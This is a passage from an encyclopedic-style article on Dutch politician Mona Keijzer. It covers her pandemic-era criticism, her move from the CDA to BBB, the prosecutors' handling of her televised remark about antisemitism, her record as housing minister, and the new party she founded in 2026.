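Commentators said in 2021 that no member of a Dutch government had been dismissed outright since the Second World War. This is true if "outright" means without having offered to resign. Others had resigned under heavy pressure, such as integration minister Ella Vogelaar, who stepped down in 2008 when her party leader withdrew his confidence. Keijzer's case was unusual mainly because she refused to resign.

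### Petition and essays

In early 2022 Keijzer and De Vierde Golf, a group critical of coronavirus policy, started the petition Onverdeeld Open ("Undividedly Open") against the access pass, which drew thousands of signatures. Her Eerste Kamer CV describes the petition as a successful contribution to the debate. The cabinet abolished the pass that February, but a milder variant of the virus had already weakened the case for it, so the petition's effect is hard to establish.

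In December 2022 she and Tijmen Wisman, a privacy lawyer, published an article whose title states its thesis that a substantive test against fundamental rights is an essential condition for government intervention. At the inquiry she said that the cabinet had hardly weighed its pandemic measures against these rights. A senior official had testified that civil servants did check the measures against fundamental rights. Keijzer thought they listed the rights involved without seriously considering whether a measure should go ahead. Her complaint is hard to test from outside, because a careful assessment can also lead to a measure being approved.

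Her essay on why government fails, "The road to hell is paved with good intentions", won a competition in June 2023. In her testimony, she explained more fully how she thought government had failed in the pandemic. Ministers relied on experts, she said, and the experts relied on models that outsiders could not inspect. Parliament approved the measures, and judges, who review such decisions with restraint, referred back to the same experts, so each check depended on the one before it. She concluded that "the democratic rule of law has failed", according to Nieuws.nl's *Keijzer* (2026).

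Keijzer said in Wynia's Week's *Mona Keijzer, 5 jaar na corona* that crisis bodies should include real dissenters. Her testimony suggests this would not be enough. She said that mayors and the head of the government's social research institute had attended the meetings, but that dissent was useless as long as hospital admissions decided the outcome. Rutte disagreed that critics had gone unheard, saying in Nieuws.nl's *Rutte* (2026) that the government listened to people who suggested improvements.

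### From the CDA to BBB

Keijzer left the CDA in early August 2023, after 34 years. She most clearly explained the rift by pointing to the coronavirus pass. She thought a Christian Democratic party should have debated whether the pass fitted its principles, and the CDA never properly did. That quarrel was already two years old, so the timing of her departure probably had more to do with the fall of Rutte's fourth cabinet over asylum in July, which brought an election in November.

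BBB had grown out of the farmers' protests of 2019. It opposed forcing livestock farmers to sell up in order to cut nitrogen emissions, and argued that politicians in The Hague neglected the countryside. Many of its voters had once supported the CDA, and Van der Plas was a former member. In March 2023 the party won the provincial elections.

On 1 September BBB presented Keijzer as second on its list and its candidate for prime minister, a post Van der Plas did not want. Keijzer had experience of government, which the party lacked. BBB also recruited MPs from the PVV and JA21, another right-wing party. NL Times' *BBB names Mona Keijzer as prime minister candidate* (2023) notes that BBB had fallen in the polls from 27 seats in early July to 12 in late August. Asylum had replaced farming as the main issue, and Omtzigt had founded his own party. Without him in the race, BBB would have polled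 at 21 seats.

BBB had little chance of supplying the prime minister by the time Keijzer became its candidate for the post. It won 7 seats on 22 November. Keijzer received 43,005 votes, more than twice as many as in 2021 but about a quarter of her total in 2017.

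## Housing minister, break with BBB and a new party, 2024 to 2026

After the election of November 2023, BBB negotiated a coalition with Wilders's PVV, the VVD and New Social Contract (NSC), the party Omtzigt had founded. Keijzer assisted Van der Plas in the talks and was BBB's spokesperson on several subjects, including migration and digital affairs. In spring 2024 she raised the idea of declaring parts of Ukraine safe so that refugees could return, and suggested that those who stayed pay more towards their shelter. In mid-May the four parties reached an outline agreement that included stricter integration requirements, with compulsory teaching about the Holocaust.

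### The remark about antisemitism

On 17 May 2024 Keijzer defended that plan on the talk show *Sophie & Jeroen*. Another guest, the writer Arnon Grunberg, was critical. She replied that many asylum migrants come from Islamic countries and that "hatred of Jews is almost part of the culture there", as translated in DutchNews.nl's *Keijzer won’t face charges for TV “hatred of Jews” comments* (2024). She conceded that antisemitism was not confined to people from those countries, since otherwise there would have been no Holocaust. But she then asked whether anyone denied that antisemitism is often part of the culture among people of Islamic faith, and cited Hamas.

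Several people filed criminal complaints. The public prosecutors explained their decision in a letter to the complainants (Openbaar Ministerie, 2024). They ruled out incitement because Keijzer was explaining a policy and did not urge viewers to do anything wrong. That left group insult, the offence of deliberately insulting people in public on grounds such as race or religion. Dutch courts assess this by asking whether the words are insulting in themselves, whether a context such as public debate can remove the insult, and whether the words are needlessly offensive even in that context.

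The prosecutors found the remarks insulting, although Keijzer had clearly tried not to accuse everyone in the groups she mentioned. She had spoken in a public debate, but had repeatedly presented stigmatising claims as facts without supporting them. BBB published its evidence a week later. The prosecutors thought a politician should choose her words more carefully, even on live television, and concluded she was "in principle" guilty.

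The prosecutors still dropped the case. The European Convention on Human Rights strongly protects political speech, and the Dutch constitution requires the authorities to set aside a national law where it conflicts with such a treaty. The prosecutors believed that a politician must be able to explain her plans on television without fearing criminal proceedings. They therefore set aside the Dutch provision and concluded that her remarks were not punishable. This makes it misleading to say simply that she broke the law and escaped prosecution. JNS's *Dutch court to rule on legality of discussing Muslim Jew-hate* wrongly reports that prosecutors charged her.

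The complainants could object that the prosecutors had found the political context insufficient in the three-step test, then used much the same context to drop the case. Keijzer had a finding of guilt "in principle" against her and no trial in which to contest it. Complainants went to court to force a prosecution, and she started the same kind of procedure to make the prosecutors withdraw their opinion. "Facts can never be a criminal offense", she told JNS. Both procedures were still pending according to a government answer to MPs in the 2024–25 session, published by the Tweede Kamer. No ruling has come to light since.

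Her lawyers also commissioned an expert report from the sociologist Ruud Koopmans, which he later published. *Antisemitisme in islamitische landen en onder migranten en hun nakomelingen* examines antisemitism in Islamic countries and among migrants from them and their descendants. Such research can support her claim about the countries many asylum migrants come from. It supports her broader statement about people of Islamic faith less well, because many of them grew up in the Netherlands. Hamas's views are poor evidence for either claim.

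### What a housing minister can decide

Keijzer became minister of housing and spatial planning and fourth deputy prime minister on 2 July 2024, in a cabinet led by Dick Schoof, a former senior civil servant who belonged to no party. Housing had been without its own ministry since 2010. She knew planning law and had been an alderwoman for housing in Waterland. According to her Eerste Kamer CV, she had also sat on the supervisory board of the construction company HSB Bouw from November 2022 until she took office.

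According to the same CV, her tasks included rent policy, rent benefit, large building sites, national spatial planning, state property and making buildings more sustainable. She could propose laws, change some rules by decree, distribute subsidies and designate sites for national support. But municipalities decide most local plans and permits, and developers and housing corporations (non-profit landlords that own most social housing) commission the homes. She also could not set interest rates or building costs.

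The cabinet kept her predecessor Hugo de Jonge's target of 100,000 new homes a year and set aside 1 billion euros a year for five years. Spread evenly, that is 10,000 euros per home, a small part of the cost of building one. The money could help pay for roads, bridges or soil clean-up where a project would otherwise make a loss, but it could not pay for the building programme.

Nitrogen emissions also constrained housebuilding. Construction emits nitrogen compounds that damage protected nature, so a project near a vulnerable area may need a nature permit. A week after Keijzer's housing summit in December 2024, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, made it harder for projects to avoid the permit when they offset new emissions against old ones on the same site. Cobouw's *Stikstofuitspraken worden zelfs nuchtere Mona Keijzer te veel* describes her exasperation when such rulings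 came up in a housing debate, shortly after she called herself an optimist. BBB's own position on farmers' emissions made the problem harder to solve.

### The housing summit and building rules

On 11 December 2024 Keijzer brought together municipalities, provinces, housing corporations, investors, developers and builders. They agreed to speed up the building of 75,000 homes in several places and to cooperate more closely, and the government promised to reduce regulation. According to DutchNews.nl, the corporations pledged to build 30,000 rental homes a year, and developers agreed that 30 per cent of all new homes would be social housing, with rents capped at just over 900 euros a month.

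The most disputed point was De Jonge's requirement that two thirds of new homes be affordable, a category that also includes mid-market rentals and cheaper homes for sale. Developers and investors earn less on such homes and said the requirement made projects unprofitable. Keijzer kept it but applied it to each region instead of each project. A project on an expensive inner-city site could then go ahead with fewer affordable homes if other places in the region built more. Wealthy municipalities could leave the affordable homes to their neighbours, so the compromise works only if somebody holds each municipality to its share.

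After the summit, she chose 24 locations for faster construction, NL Times reported in June 2025. It reported in July that the government was planning four new neighbourhoods of at least 3,500 homes each, and in September that the government had designated 127 sites for 1.65 million homes by 2050. Municipalities, railway planners and grid companies can see from the designations where to prepare, but designating a site doesn't finance the homes or connect them to the electricity grid.

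Keijzer also wanted fewer building requirements and shorter appeals. Builders complain that municipalities add their own demands to the national rules, which makes it hard to build the same house in different towns. Some of those demands, for example on greenery or parking, exist because residents want them. To shorten appeals, she took over a bill from De Jonge under which objections to larger housing projects go to the Council of State without a lower court hearing them first. The House passed it in July 2025.

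The argument for this change is that one objector can hold up hundreds of homes for years, even with a weak case. The argument against it is that residents lose one of their two chances to convince a judge. The change also fits awkwardly with Keijzer's criticism of the pandemic years, when she thought judges were too reluctant to question the government. She could answer that a housing plan rarely restricts fundamental rights as the access pass did, and that residents could still go to the country's highest administrative court.

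### Rents

On 1 July 2024, the day before Keijzer took office, De Jonge's law on affordable rents came into force. It extended binding maximum rents, based on a points system for a home's size and quality, from social housing to the mid-market. Many private landlords sold their properties. In April 2025 Keijzer proposed changing the points system so that landlords could charge more and had a reason to keep letting. Such a change helps people who earn too much for social housing and too little to buy, if it keeps homes on the rental market. However, homes that landlords sell remain part of the housing stock, and some first-time buyers benefit. DutchNews.nl's *Housing minister’s rent rise plan can’t count on MPs’ support* (2025) reported that a majority of MPs opposed her changes.

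In the same month the coalition, at the PVV's urging, agreed to freeze social rents for 2025 and 2026. This would have helped some two million households and saved the state money on rent benefit. But the corporations were counting on higher rents to fund part of what they had promised at the summit. A landlord who skips a rent increase also loses income in every later year, because the next increase starts from a lower rent. The coalition had arranged no lasting compensation for that loss. The developers' association Neprom warned that the agreement on social housing was at risk.

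MPs asked for the documents behind the decision and discussed her response with her on 21 May, according to the agenda in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). A week later the Council of State, which also advises on bills, gave this one its most negative verdict. On 3 June the PVV left the coalition and the cabinet fell. Keijzer dropped the bill the same day.

In *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening*, Keijzer (2025) wrote that she scrapped the rent freeze because the bill had no majority in parliament and because, without compensation, the freeze would have seriously harmed construction and energy improvements and been legally vulnerable. From 1 July landlords could therefore raise a social rent by up to 5 per cent, and housing corporations could raise their rents by 4.5 per cent on average. Zeno Winkels, director of the tenants' association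 Woonbond, called the tenant "the victim of coalition political games" (DutchNews.nl, *Keijzer scraps social housing rent freeze as cabinet collapses*, 2025).

Winkels had a point, since tenants had been promised a freeze and got an increase. Keijzer was right to drop the bill, but the housing corporations had already spent weeks unsure of their future income. Most of the blame belongs to the coalition leaders who agreed on a freeze without paying for it. Keijzer had told parliament that the plan was complicated, yet she prepared the bill anyway. She kept her objections to official channels until the coalition collapsed, although in 2021 she had publicly opposed a cabinet decision.

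### Refugees and social housing

After the PVV ministers left, Keijzer also became responsible for receiving asylum seekers and Ukrainians. Her earlier idea that Ukrainians should pay more became policy in July 2025, when the cabinet decided to double their monthly contribution for shelter, NL Times reported. Her most contested proposal concerned refugees who already had a residence permit.

Each municipality must house a set number of these refugees, and many give them priority for social housing. Keijzer's bill would have phased in a ban on priority based on refugee status. She argued that other people had waited too long and that equal treatment means treating equal cases equally. The opposing argument is that the cases are not equal, because refugees leave an asylum centre without having built up years on a waiting list and seldom have family or friends nearby to stay with.

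The Council of State criticised the ban in its advice of 17 September 2025, which Staten-Generaal published with the minister's reply. According to Tweede Kamer (2026), the Council thought the ban would breach the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, because the cabinet's measures to give refugees an equal starting position were unlikely to work in time. Municipalities would also still have to house refugees while losing the instrument they used to do it. Refugees who cannot find a home stay in asylum centres, which were already short of room. The cabinet considered the ban objectively justified and backed Keijzer's plan in early October, NL Times reported.

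The next cabinet withdrew the bill. Like Keijzer, it wanted to end refugees' priority for housing, but only after creating enough alternative housing for them to use between the asylum centre and a regular home (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening*, 2026). On 23 April 2026 Keijzer, by then an MP again, submitted the same text as a private member's bill with two colleagues (Keijzer, Claassen and Clemminck, *Geleidende brief*, 2026).

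The two sides now disagree mainly about timing. Keijzer wants the ban first, to press the government and municipalities to find other housing, while her successor wants the housing first. Her bill does poorly on the test for restricting fundamental rights that she had applied to the access pass. The Council doubted that the accompanying measures would work in time, and waiting until alternative housing is ready is a milder way to reach the same goal.

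### Homes built

Statistics Netherlands counted about 69,000 newly built homes in 2024, about 31,000 below the target. Conversions of offices and other additions brought the total to about 82,000. Keijzer was minister for only half of that year, and her summit took place three weeks before the year ended.

A home usually takes about two years from permit to completion, and the planning before the permit often takes longer. Most homes finished in 2024 and 2025 therefore had permits from before Keijzer took office, and those permits reflected the high interest rates and building costs of 2022 and 2023. She deserves little blame for the shortfall. Most of the homes at the 24 locations she chose in June 2025 will be built under her successors.

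The summit agreement was her clearest success, because organisations with conflicting interests signed it and she kept the affordability requirement despite pressure from the industry. Her record on legislation is weaker. MPs opposed her changes to the points system, she withdrew the rent freeze, and the next cabinet withdrew the ban on priority. She had eleven months in office before the cabinet fell, then served almost nine more as a caretaker.

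### The break with BBB

In the election of 29 October 2025, BBB fell from seven seats to four. Keijzer, again second on the list, received 111,839 votes, more than two and a half times her 2023 total. This was about 40 per cent of the roughly 280,000 votes cast for BBB, compared with about 9 per cent two years earlier.

Keijzer has argued that her votes were worth about two seats. Voters cast roughly 10.57 million valid votes for 150 seats, or about 70,500 per seat, so her total was worth 1.6 seats, slightly below her estimate. Some of her voters would also have chosen BBB without her. Still, these votes are better evidence of a personal following than her larger totals for the CDA, because voters who choose the first woman on a list would have picked Van der Plas.

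According to Keijzer, the party agreed shortly after the election that she would succeed Van der Plas as leader of the party and its parliamentary group. Her colleagues in the group then changed their minds, and on 13 February 2026 they chose Henk Vermeer, a co-founder of BBB. Vermeer concentrated on agriculture, while Keijzer wanted the party to campaign on other subjects too, such as asylum and migration.

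BBB's choice of Vermeer is understandable. The farmers' party had just lost almost half its seats and could expect him to keep its remaining rural supporters. But it passed over the candidate who had won two-fifths of its votes. If the agreement was as Keijzer describes it, she had good reason to feel misled, although a parliamentary group is free to choose its own leader.

She left the group on 23 February, the day her term as minister ended, and kept her seat because Dutch seats belong to the individual MP. That left BBB with three seats. Some members called for mediation. At a special party meeting on 27 March, she announced that she was leaving the party itself.

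### Project 2029 and the new party

On 27 August 2026 Keijzer presented Project 2029, a "social-conservative" movement intended to prepare for a party. Dagblad010's *Mona Keijzer: andere rechtse partijen hebben het laten liggen* (2026) lists her main aims: a smaller government, "rigorous" cuts to subsidies, less migration, more freedom for entrepreneurs and an end to what she considers excessive sustainability policy. She said she wanted to win 20 or 30 seats in the House and become the country's first female prime minister. At 2025 turnout, 20 seats would require about 1.4 million votes, more than twelve times her personal vote total.

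According to the article, these ideas differ little from those of other right-wing parties. Keijzer answered that those parties don't carry out their plans and keep expecting government to solve problems. But her own ministry spent a billion euros a year on getting homes built, so she would have to explain which subsidies she now considers unnecessary.

She also wants to stop basing policy on models such as those of the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), which calculates the effects of budgets and election programmes. This extends her criticism of the pandemic models to economic policy. A government still has to estimate what a tax cut will cost or how many homes people will need in 2050, and others can check the estimate more easily if it comes from a published model. Models can be wrong, however, and ministers can use them to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

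Keijzer says she wants to unite the right. The pollster Peter Kanne thought she would probably win votes, because new parties usually do, but that another party would weaken the right, according to NPO Radio 1's *Mona Keijzer start nieuwe politieke beweging*. In the Dutch system, a political camp loses few seats by splitting its vote, since a party needs less than 1 per cent to enter the House. The split causes more difficulty after the election, when more parties have to agree on a coalition and small groups have to cover every subject. Annelien Bredenoord, a former D66 leader in the senate, said in the same broadcast that one member cannot scrutinise legislation alone. Keijzer has been a one-member group since February.

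She would launch a party only if she found enough money and suitable people. Insiders cited in Hart van Nederland's *Mona Keijzer kondigt volgens bronnen maandag eigen partij aan* (2026) said she had both by early December. On 3 December she confirmed that she had started the party, and she plans to announce its name and the people joining it on 7 December. The same report gives Amersfoort as the location. Former education minister Gouke Moes and former defence state secretary Gijs Tuinman, who both served for BBB in the Schoof cabinet, have already joined her.

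Groot-Waterland's *Mona Keijzer begint eigen partij en koerst af op Provinciale Statenverkiezingen* (2026) reports that the party will almost certainly take part in the provincial elections of March 2027, in nine or ten of the twelve provinces, a number it takes from *De Telegraaf*. Provincial councillors also elect the senate, so a good result would give Keijzer influence over national legislation long before the next regular House election. She has also looked for supporters outside BBB, including at an NSC congress, but the report suggests that most who have joined come from BBB. BBB won the 2023 provincial elections and has the most to lose.
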